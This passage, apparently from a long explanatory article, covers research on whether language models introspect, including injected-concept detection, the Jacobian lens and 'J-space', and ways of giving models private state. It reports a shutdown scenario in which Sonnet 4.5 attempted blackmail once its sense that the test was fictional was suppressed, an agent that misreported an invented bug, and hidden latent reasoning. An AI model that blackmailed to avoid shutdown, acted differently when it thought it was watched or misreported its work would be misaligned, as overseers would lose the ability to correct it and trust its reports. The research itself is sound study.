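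To test this account, the researchers set the gates in an injected run back to their normal values, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept when forced to guess fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detection and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms. Removing the features that most directly promoted "yes" had no meaningful effect. In 23% of tests with pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions, so the vectors didn't work simply by pointing towards "yes", which should have made only one direction detectable.

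The ability to detect injected thoughts appeared in the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage, false positives fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Later training can also hide the ability. Removing the direction in the activations that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from zero to 7.3%. Chatbots may learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse, which could also explain why the signal for "yes" fades in the last blocks.

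No single attention head was important for detection in Gemma, perhaps because the change was already present in the column that produced the answer. In the task with ten labelled tokens, attention had to bring the information from an earlier position, and Zou and colleagues found the heads that do this. A group of 32 heads in the middle blocks affects whether the model reports a change. One or two heads in a later block, which they call router heads, help determine which token it names. When a token has been changed, the router heads attend more strongly to the token just after it, which has presumably picked up the change through attention.

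The researchers then combined the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the token from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the token from the first group's run in only 3% to 5%. To test what the first group's outputs depended on, the researchers separated the effect of changed keys and values from the effect of changed queries and attention weights. Removing the effect of the changed keys and values reduced accuracy more than removing the other effect. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that a model's report about an earlier position can depend on changes in the cached vectors.

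Whether such a circuit amounts to introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues require a second-order process that represents something about the model's other representations. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length. The rule would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but it would not represent that state as anything. Zou and colleagues require less. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, doesn't come from the text, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. Their circuit meets this standard better than the simple rule does, because the router heads can carry the correct location while the other heads prevent the model from reporting it. But they studied only one kind of change, which they made themselves,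 and don't know whether the same heads play any part when a model describes its own state without being asked to find an injection.

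## Is there a distinct part of the model that monitors and controls the rest?

The circuits that detect an injected concept respond to one artificial kind of change. A metacognitive layer would have to represent the model's own processing more broadly. To count as a distinct part, it would also have to be a bounded set of representations that an experimenter could separate from the rest of the activations. A representation of uncertainty about whether an animal is a spider would belong to this layer if it made the model hedge or re-examine the input, but a representation of the spider itself would not, however useful.

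### Signals of knowing and not knowing

Much of the research has concentrated on confidence, because a model that could tell its good answers from its bad ones would be monitoring its own work. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, distinguishes calibration from sensitivity. A model that gets 70% of questions right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it has no sensitivity. Its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't use that confidence to decide which questions to leave unanswered.

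A common measure of sensitivity comes from psychology:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

Here d′ measures how well the model distinguishes right options from wrong ones, and meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means that the confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answer, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost. According to the survey, Wang and colleagues found ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 in small open models when they calculated confidence from the token probabilities. Dai found ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 when models stated their confidence as a number. The two studies used different models and questions, so their ratios are only roughly comparable. But Dai also found that when models could choose any number from 0 to 100, over 75% of their responses fell on three values, and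 that a scale from 0 to 20 gave better ratios. Models therefore seem to lose some information about their confidence when they state it.

A model monitors itself only if some part of it reads the model's uncertainty and uses it. Informative token probabilities don't show that this happens, because they are the end product of answering, and any classifier produces something similar. A part doing this at a later position would have access only to indirect traces of the uncertainty in the KV cache.

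The evidence that models use such signals is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models predict their own success at a task better than chance, but don't improve with experience of the task, and that reasoning models do no better than others. Liu and colleagues report that activations often contain information about how difficult a problem is without the model changing its approach. In one case, a probe outside the model, trained on such information, improved decisions about when to use a tool. Ackerman, however, tested models in games where they had to act on what they knew instead of describing it, and found that they could sometimes anticipate their own answers and use this information.

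*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default. Features for familiar names suppress this circuit, so the model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to name the sport played by an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated these features artificially, the model answered that Batkin played chess. An internal signal therefore controls whether this model answers. The signal is crude because a model can recognise a name even when it has no other information about the person, and it may then make up an answer.

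According to Liu and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether a single mechanism produces all these signals. Cacioli found that a model's M-ratio varies between subject areas, which fits several specialised mechanisms better than one general monitor. This is weak evidence because a general monitor could also work better in some subjects than in others.

### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback experiments, people see a score computed from their own brain activity and learn to raise or lower it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models:

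1. They chose a direction in the activations of one block. One choice was the direction that best separated moral from immoral behaviour in a set of short first-person descriptions. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much of the variation in the activations they account for. Most of these have no clear meaning.
2. They ran the model on each sentence, measured its average activation along the chosen direction, and turned the result into a label, 0 or 1.
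3. They showed the model up to 256 sentences with their labels.
4. They asked it either to label a new sentence or to write one that would earn a given label.

Llama 3.1 8B labelled new sentences more accurately when it was given more examples. It was most accurate with the moral direction, and more accurate with components that accounted for a lot of the variation than with those that accounted for little. Its accuracy stayed well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Li and colleagues conclude that the model can monitor only a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than its activations have.

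However, this task doesn't require the model to monitor anything. The text determines the activations, so the model could learn from the examples that label 1 goes with stories about stealing, then label a new story by its content. Singh and colleagues raised the same objection to a similar study, in which a classifier given only two words did as well as the models. When a component has no clear meaning, it is less obvious what feature of the text would explain the model's success, but there could be one.

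To measure control, the researchers compared the model's activations when it was imitating each label:

d = (average score for label 1 − average score for label 0) / standard deviation.

The model could move its activations in the requested direction, most strongly for the moral direction, and the effect grew with the number of examples. Its control was imprecise, since for the components with the most variation, prompts aimed at some other direction usually had a larger effect than prompts aimed at the component itself. The model also chose its own words in this task, so it could succeed just by choosing a suitable topic. For example, writing a sentence about theft will produce the activations that go with theft.

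### Thinking of one thing while writing another

A stricter test fixes the words the model has to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how strongly the activations over the sentence resembled his vector for that word. The resemblance was stronger when he told the models to think about the word than when he told them not to, but above the baseline in both cases. In Claude Opus 4.1, the trace of the word had faded by the last blocks, so it did not push the model towards writing the word.

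The models had some control over activations that weren't needed to write the sentence. But the instruction contained the word "aquariums", and attention could have carried that word into the new sentence regardless of what the instruction said about it. To measure the instruction's effect, researchers also need to test a prompt that merely mentions the word. Anthropic did this a few months later with a new method for reading activations.

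### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from the question of which parts of a model's activations it is ready to put into words. Suppose an experimenter slightly changes the residual stream h in block b at position t. The change will affect the residual stream in the final block at that position and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes the effect. It is different for every prompt, so the researchers average it:

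J(b) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(b, t),

where the average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 samples of ordinary text. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(b) · h)),

where W is the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Because the average includes later positions, it also captures effects that travel through cached keys and values.

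The logit lens uses the same formula without J(b), so it treats a vector from a middle block as if it had come from the last one. The Jacobian corrects for the changes that the blocks in between make. The averaging removes effects that occur only in particular texts. In a question about the number of legs, for example, a representation of a spider makes "8" more likely, but over many kinds of text it mainly makes "spider" more likely.

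In each block, the lens gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of all the activations one can build by adding a few of these vectors, usually 25 at most, with positive weights. It isn't a separate compartment of the network, because the lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream and can together span all of it. Only the restriction to a few vectors at a time sets the J-space apart. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

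The J-space also operates only in the middle of the network. On a depth scale from 0 at the bottom to 100 at the top, the lens gives mostly noise below about 38, coherent concepts from there to about 92, and mainly predictions of the next token above that. The lens could simply be failing to read the lower blocks, so the researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on it. They blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the lower blocks, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38 upward, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The network's processing does change at about that depth, but the test doesn't show that the lower blocks hold nothing the model could put into words.

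### What the J-space controls

The researchers had Claude think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the soccer and rugby lens vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged, Claude answered "Rugby". In a larger version with 14 categories, the swap brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

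The lens selects vectors for their effect on the model's output, so some effect of this kind was guaranteed. The researchers therefore also built concept vectors without the lens, using Lindsey's "Tell me about" method, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. After the researchers rescaled both parts to the same size, the swap worked in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the remainder.

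A second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The lens showed "spider" in the middle blocks. Replacing it with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, the researchers again compared the lens vectors with the two parts of a separately built representation of the intermediate concept.

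| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space, since later blocks could use the remainder to recompute the concept. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% lower in the network than swapping the answer, so the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This makes it unlikely that swapping "spider" worked only because its vector contains some of the vector for "8".

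The model can use the same vector to answer different questions. Swapping the vector for France with the one for China changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the correct answer for the new item in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for number words don't match the representations it uses.

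Claude can use the same information through the J-space in one task and without it in another. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Claude also broke lines in about the right place when continuing a text with regular line breaks, although no character count appeared in the lens. When asked for the line length, it answered 46, and the count did appear. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect the line breaks. The J-space thus seems to hold information that the model has to report or use in a new way, while practised routines can work without it.

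Suppressing the J-space also affects some tasks much more than others. At every position, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a text about as well as before. When the researchers removed the vectors across the widest range of blocks, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it did worse at translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its J-space.

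About 1% of the attention heads in these blocks specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. Switching them off changed the most probable next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But it reduced the rate at which Claude reported injected concepts from 54% to 9%. Reports about earlier positions therefore depend heavily on a small set of heads that read J-space content from the cache.

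A small experiment is relevant to the game in which a model thinks of a number. In seven prompts, the user asked Claude to think of an item and not reveal it yet. While Claude was still reading the request, the item it later named was already at or near the top of the lens output. This usually didn't happen in the base model, the version before chat training. The choice was therefore present before the reply began, which makes a stored secret more plausible than it seemed from the game results alone. The experiment didn't test whether the item would persist through a series of questions, or whether changing it at that early point would change the answers.

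### Instructed control and its limits

The researchers repeated Lindsey's copying test with the lens. They told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in several blocks was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle blocks and "seven" in higher ones, and Claude still wrote the same sentence. Claude can therefore carry out a short calculation in its activations while writing about something else.

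It is less clear how much Claude controls these contents. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it at the top of the lens output in most trials, and telling Claude to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling Claude not to think about the concept had almost the same effect as mentioning it. Telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant to the task reduced its presence well below the level for a mention. Instructions therefore have an effect beyond priming, but mostly when they tell Claude to disregard something.

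The instructions also changed little outside the J-space. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. Real Python code moved a probe for Python, with its J-space part removed, by several standard deviations, but the instruction left this probe almost unchanged. Claude could add the label "python" with little change to its underlying representation of the code.

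Two tasks can also interfere with each other. When Claude kept citrus fruits and farm animals in mind together, the two overlapped about as often as expected by chance. When it had to do arithmetic while thinking about fruit, the two rarely appeared at the same token, and the answer to the sum appeared in 72% of trials, down from 95%.

### Representations of the model's own thinking

Most of the words in these experiments, such as "spider", "France" and "orange", are about the subject matter. A metacognitive layer would also need words about the processing itself, and some do appear. During the copying tests, "thinking", "focused" and "imagine" appeared in slightly lower blocks than the fruit or the sum. Lower blocks run first, so a representation of the mental task could help to produce its result, but the researchers didn't test this by removing the words. They also note that explicit metacognitive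 representations of this kind are "not the norm".

A more striking case came when Claude was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but "bridge" appeared in the lens, and so did "damn". In tests with 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. Neither ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively call this a trace of metacognition. But the concept itself appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The words could be a response to the instruction itself, in which case they would appear whether or not Claude had failed.

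Another signal appeared when the researchers made Claude act against its preferences. They asked it to choose between two options, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, and then began its reply with the one it normally rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, but in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the option it had been given, and it never switched to the one it preferred. When the researchers instead inserted a factual error or a choice that obviously didn't suit the person in question, Claude went along with it in only 3% of cases. The J-space seems to represent a conflict with Claude's preferences, but this had little visible influence on the reply.

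In other cases, the J-space affects how the model controls its behaviour. The researchers gave Claude sentences that implied a country without naming it, and asked it to name a different one. Removing the implied country's lens vector from the lower part of the J-space band made Claude about five times as likely to name that country by mistake. The same change hardly affected its ability to name the country when asked. The model apparently needs an early representation of a country, such as France, to avoid naming it. This is a form of control, but it relies on a representation of a country, not of the model's own processing.

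A safety test gave a similar result. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that a company was about to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. As the model read the scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. It never attempted blackmail in 180 unaltered runs. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model's unspoken assessment that the scenario was fake was therefore helping to prevent blackmail, although in most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Again, the assessment was about the situation rather than how the model was processing it.

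Training can add representations that come closer to self-evaluation. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They tested it without asking for a reflection, in long transcripts where an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale where 0 means admitting the invention and 1 means presenting it as real, the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "reflection" were more active in the J-space before the report began. Removing 176 vectors for such words raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without the extra training. These representations clearly influenced the model's behaviour, but it is harder to say whether they represent its own conduct or simply the topic of ethics.

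### A monitor or a shared format?

The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, an account of conscious processing in the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel, and a piece of information becomes conscious when a shared system with limited capacity makes it available to all of them. Such a workspace distributes information but doesn't have to monitor anything.

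Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, draw the same distinction with their colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They separate global availability, the ability to select information for flexible use, from self-monitoring, the ability to gather information about oneself and reason with it. They think the J-space meets the criterion for global availability, but see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also point out that the J-space uses the same units that carry all the model's other information, whereas they expect the brain's workspace to have dedicated cells.

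The suppression experiments support this reading. If the J-space were mainly a monitor, removing it should have affected self-assessment more than other abilities, but it also damaged translation and analogies. It made Claude's descriptions flatter and more mechanical, both of its own experience and of a person opening a long-awaited letter. The J-space is bounded and influences later processing, as a metacognitive layer must, but its contents are mostly about the task. It is therefore better described as a shared format in which any block can find a concept it needs. Representations such as "thinking" or "BUT" can also appear in that format, and chat training seems to make this more common.

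The neurofeedback results are compatible with this description. Llama models also did best with directions that had a clear meaning and could report only a small part of their activations. Nobody has checked whether the part they can report is the same as the J-space.

### The objection about recurrence

One might object that the J-space can't be a real workspace because a transformer has no feedback loops within a forward pass. In the brain, the workspace depends on recurrent connections, through which later stages of processing feed back to earlier ones and keep information active. Recurrent processing theory, a rival account of consciousness, holds that a single sweep from input to output is never conscious, however far it goes.

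The Anthropic researchers reply that the number of successive steps may be what matters, rather than the loop itself. A network without loops can do anything a recurrent network does, for as many steps as it has blocks. When a prompt contained (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens in Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively higher blocks. A longer chain of steps has to go through written tokens, and on this view, rereading them is part of how the model uses its workspace. The researchers leave open whether this is close enough to what the brain does.

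Their reply works well for reasoning, but less well for self-control. Suppose the model settles on the wrong meaning of a word at height 40, and a representation at height 60 registers the conflict. Because of the one-way rule, that signal can reach the lower blocks only if the model writes something like "wait" in its reasoning or its answer. In a brain with feedback, the signal could change the earlier interpretation directly.

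### Independent tests and criticism

Anthropic has published its code, and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia has fitted lenses for dozens of open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, reports a small test on Gemma 3-4B with the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spider" or a close variant first in blocks 22 to 24 of 34, and then words such as "legs" ranked higher. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after block 26. The test shows that the Jacobian lens can find an unstated concept in a small open model, but it covered one prompt and involved no swaps, so it does not show that the model uses the concept. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. His commentary appears in the same collection as the one by Dehaene and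 colleagues.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness and objects that it is based on what a model can put into words. The J-space paper takes no position on subjective experience, and Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) points out that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels anything. A version of the objection also applies to claims about how the model works. The researchers chose the lens vectors for their effect on the model's words, so it isn't surprising that these vectors affect its reports. The results on two-step questions are harder to dismiss, because the experiments could have shown that the rest of the activation, which holds most of the variance, carried the reasoning.

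The lens also has limits that could cause it to miss a monitor. It has vectors only for concepts with single-token names, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". It lists concepts without the relations between them, so "unsure" next to "spider" would not show what the model was unsure about. A monitor that worked through unnamed signals, like the gate features that suppress reports of injected concepts, might not appear at all. The researchers similarly warn that a harmful habit that had become automatic could bypass the J-space, as line breaking does.

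## What can be added to give a model lasting private state?

A standard transformer's cache depends only on the text and the weights, so it can't hold different secrets in two games with the same text. The model also can't send a result from a high block back to a low one except through a sampled token.

Engineers have found ways around both limits. Some change only the text the model receives, and others change the network. For a secret to differ between two games that look identical to the user, the system has to make a random draw and keep the result where the user can't see it. Hidden text can do this, but a redesigned network usually can't do it alone, because it still computes the same internal state from the same input.

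### Reasoning kept between turns

Suppose a model hosting Hangman writes "the word is planet" in its reasoning and then tells the player that it has a word. The software samples the reasoning tokens, so the word can vary even if the reply is always the same. If the software keeps the reasoning in the context in later turns, the model can attend to "planet" whenever the player guesses a letter. If the software deletes the reasoning, the model has only the public reply, which doesn't contain the word.

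It used to be normal to delete a model's reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes conversations that keep each step's input and output but discard its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-5.6 keeps the reasoning from all turns by default, while earlier models keep only the current turn's. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5 and all the Fable and Mythos models as keeping reasoning from earlier turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played Hangman without a stored word in November 2025, does not keep it. Google made the same change with Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *사고 서명*, the Korean version of its page on thought signatures.

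Whoever runs an open model can often choose whether to keep its earlier reasoning. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, offers a setting that keeps or removes it for Qwen 3.6 and 3.8. All these rules apply to developers' programs, and consumer apps may differ. Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation on whether a consumer voice product keeps its reasoning between turns.

Anthropic counts a whole series of tool calls as one turn, so even its older models keep their reasoning while an agent works through a task without a new message from the user.

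Users see at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a second model. The full reasoning goes to the developer's program as an encrypted block. The program sends the block back with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the model. A player could therefore have the secret word on their own computer without being able to read it. Google's encrypted blocks never expire, so a program can resume a conversation much later.

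Kept reasoning can still be lost. Mythos 5.2 is the only other model that can read Fable 5.2's reasoning, so if a developer switches from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 in the middle of a Hangman game, the secret word is lost even though the visible conversation is complete. In long conversations, software may also compress earlier turns, and the word is lost if the compression doesn't preserve it. OpenAI compresses them into an encrypted item that carries important state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens.

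Editing the conversation can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on the newest models, the server checks whether the system prompt, tools or earlier messages have changed since Claude wrote the reasoning. If they have, it returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this, removes the reasoning. Anthropic introduced the check because people were editing conversations to make Claude print its hidden reasoning, which they could use to train other models.

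Menon and colleagues rewrote an agent's system prompt halfway through a task. In an experiment like theirs, the check would let the agent continue only without the reasoning it had written for its old goal. That might make the new goal easier to adopt, although the agent's past trades would still be in the text. OpenAI similarly advises developers to keep earlier reasoning when a task's goals and priorities stay the same and to drop it when it is no longer relevant.

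### A notebook for the model

A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to arrive at one word, so keeping all of it takes a lot of space. Baldelli and colleagues tested a shorter private text instead, which the software adds to the prompt on every turn without showing it to the player. The text has sections for goals and plans, important facts, and current inferences. It usually stayed under 100 tokens, while keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much space.

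They compared two ways of updating the text. In the autonomous version, the model decides when to use its memory tools. In the workflow version, the software runs a fixed sequence of steps that includes the update. The table shows the percentage of 50 games in which each model passed the forking test, with Hangman first in each cell and the hidden-illness exercise second. Both notebook rows are for the simplest kind of update, where the model rewrites the whole text.

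| Private state | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| All reasoning kept | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
| Notebook, autonomous | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
| Notebook, workflow | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

The workflow notebook did better than the autonomous one with every model on both tasks. The difference in Hangman was largest for Qwen3 32B, which scored 92% with the workflow notebook and 12% with the autonomous one. More elaborate ways of editing the text, such as changing single lines, mostly lowered the workflow version's scores.

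Qwen3 32B failed most of the medical games even when all its reasoning was kept. It often told the other player what illness it had, which counted as a failure. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it too open. A private place to write is therefore not enough if the model reveals what it wrote there.

Four existing memory systems also failed. They save facts from a conversation and retrieve the relevant ones later, but the secret word was never in the conversation, so they had nothing to save. With them, the models passed at most 14% of the Hangman games. ChatGPT's memory feature was switched on in the five voice games of Bulls-and-Cows, but it didn't help either.

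### A secret the model can't read

A notebook depends on the model to choose a secret, write it down, use it correctly and not reveal it. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose taking all four jobs away from the model. Their protocol for Bulls-and-Cows, Commit-Score-Reveal, works as follows:

1. An ordinary server draws the secret number at random, along with a second random value of 128 bits called a salt. It stores both in a record that nothing can change.
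2. The server combines the salt and the number and computes their SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of 256 bits. The model tells the player the fingerprint before the first guess.
3. For each guess, the model sends the digits to the server. The server works out the score, and the model only reads it out.
4. When the game ends, the server reveals the number and the salt. The player's app computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches.

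The model has no tool for reading the number before the end, so a player can't talk it into revealing it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the number either, because it is computed with the salt. If it weren't, a player could compute the fingerprints of all 27,216 possible numbers and look for the match.

The fingerprint also prevents a kind of cheating that checking the host's answers for consistency can't detect. A host without a fixed number could always give the answer that leaves the most possibilities open. In simulations, such a host never contradicted itself, but the guesser needed 41% more guesses on average than with an honest host. Under Commit-Score-Reveal, the host must reveal a number that matches both its answers and the fingerprint.

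In a voice game, the model would speak only the first eight characters of the fingerprint, and the app would show the rest. The full fingerprint matters because eight characters hold only 32 bits. A dishonest server could try combinations of another number and a new salt until one gave the same eight characters. That would take about 4.3 billion tries, which a modern graphics card can do quickly.

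Kocakir and Ugurdag have not yet tested the protocol with a language model. The protocol's guarantees come from the server's code and the hash, though a model could still misread a guess or announce the wrong score. They also describe a simpler option, which is to put the number in a hidden system message. The model could use the number directly, but it would have to do the scoring itself and might reveal the number when asked.

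### Saved caches

*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes a long-term memory for personal assistants that saves the KV cache of each conversation along with its text. When the user asks about something from months ago, the software loads the saved caches, adds the question to each one and combines the answers. Kfir and Kfir propose this because memory systems lose information when they summarise or select. In a published test with 97 questions, GPT-4o scored 0.918 when it read the full history, while ChatGPT, using the same model with its own memory system, scored 0.577.

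Like any KV cache, a saved one lets the model avoid processing the text again but adds no information to it. It also works only with the model that made it. Kfir and Kfir therefore treat the text as the real record, and the software goes back to the text when a cache is missing or the model has changed.

With ordinary models, storing the cache for an assistant that processes 30,000 tokens a day would take 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes per user for each year of use, compared with about 49 megabytes for the text. The software reads each conversation separately, so attention can't connect a plan made in March with a correction made in April. A later step has to combine what the model finds in each conversation. Kfir and Kfir have not yet measured how good the answers are.

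By contrast, the software developer Ronacher (2025) writes in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* that replaying the tokens recovers the text but not the exact working state the model had built. If the program replays every token, the rebuilt state differs from the original only by rounding errors. His point is stronger for someone who has only the visible conversation, since the provider may have added instructions, search results or reasoning that the user never received.

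A saved cache could hold more than the current text if the software deleted a passage but kept the entries computed after it. For example, if the model's reasoning included "planet" when it wrote "I have a word", the keys and values for that reply may contain traces of "planet" even after the reasoning is deleted. This normally doesn't happen because services reuse a cache only when the beginning of the text matches exactly. Keeping the old entries on purpose would give the model a private memory, but an unreliable one, because the model hasn't been trained to store a secret there.

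### Training the cache as a memory

Video generators have a similar problem to agents on long tasks, because a cat in the first second of a video should still look like the same cat four minutes later. In *dKV Forcing*, Li and Zhu (2026) study generators that produce a video in short segments. After each segment, the network runs once more to write keys and values into a cache, which is its only source of information about earlier segments when it generates later ones.

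In these models, the same weights generate the current segment and write the memory of it. Li and Zhu found that these two jobs pull the weights in slightly opposite directions during training. The cosine between the two training signals was −0.08 to −0.14, where 1 means full agreement and −1 means direct opposition. They therefore added weights that adjust the key and value matrices used for writing memory, and trained these added weights only on the loss from later segments.

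The model was trained on five-second clips and then generated videos of up to four minutes. The version that generates one frame at a time had an average quality score of 80.6 on four-minute videos. An earlier method, which used the same kind of training signal without separate weights, scored 76.4. Each average covers only three training runs, and the new method's runs varied by about two points.

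A language model may have less to gain from a trained writer, because it makes its keys and values in the same pass that predicts the next token, so there is no separate writing step to train. Wu and colleagues also found that preparing for later tokens did little harm to predicting the next one, so the conflict between the two seems small in text. A trained writer might help a language model keep a goal readable over a long task, but it wouldn't let the model hold different secrets after identical texts.

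### Vectors sent back to the bottom

All the additions so far leave the one-way rule in place. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method researchers at Meta published in 2024, changes the route information takes. While the model is reasoning, the program can skip sampling and feed the vector from the top of one column directly into block 1 of the next.

In a model the size of Gemma 3-4B, that vector would take up 40,960 bits, compared with at most 18 for a token. A single step might therefore have room for Lunt's example, a rough sense of which approaches look promising. Each such step also runs all the model's blocks again, so the model could follow the cups through a long series of swaps without writing anything down.

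The vectors stay useful as long as the software keeps them or the cache entries made from them. People can't read them the way they read written reasoning, so each step could lengthen the hidden chain of computation that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure. The method also gives up some of the parallel training that made transformers practical. The program doesn't sample during these steps, so the same prompt produces the same vectors.

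Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, run the same group of blocks several times before producing a token. A network with eight blocks that ran the middle four 32 times would be 132 blocks deep. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, it could track about two billion changes of state, compared with 128 for a network of 34 blocks. This is a theoretical limit, and training might find much worse solutions.

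Looping gives a model more computation to update a state within each step, but it usually doesn't add a place to keep that state between steps. A result from the last loop at one position still can't reach the first loop at the next position except through a token.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe their models' reasoning as tokens. Nothing in their documentation suggests that GPT, Claude or Gemini models feed vectors back in this way, though the documentation contains little detail about how the networks work internally.

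### A state that every token updates

Hybrid models, by contrast, are already in use. They replace some of a transformer's attention with a recurrent state, a block of numbers that stays the same size however long the text gets. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super as examples of large released models with this design. Both also have ordinary attention with a KV cache.

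Qwen3.5 uses a method called Gated DeltaNet. If S is the state, k the key of the new token (scaled to length one) and v its value, the update is

new S = α · S · (I − β · k · kᵀ) + β · v · kᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The number α controls how much of the whole state fades, and β controls how strongly the new value replaces whatever the state held for that key. If the state links "thief" to "gardener" and the user writes "make it the butler", the update can remove the gardener and store the butler in the same place. A KV cache would keep both entries, and attention would have to find the later one.

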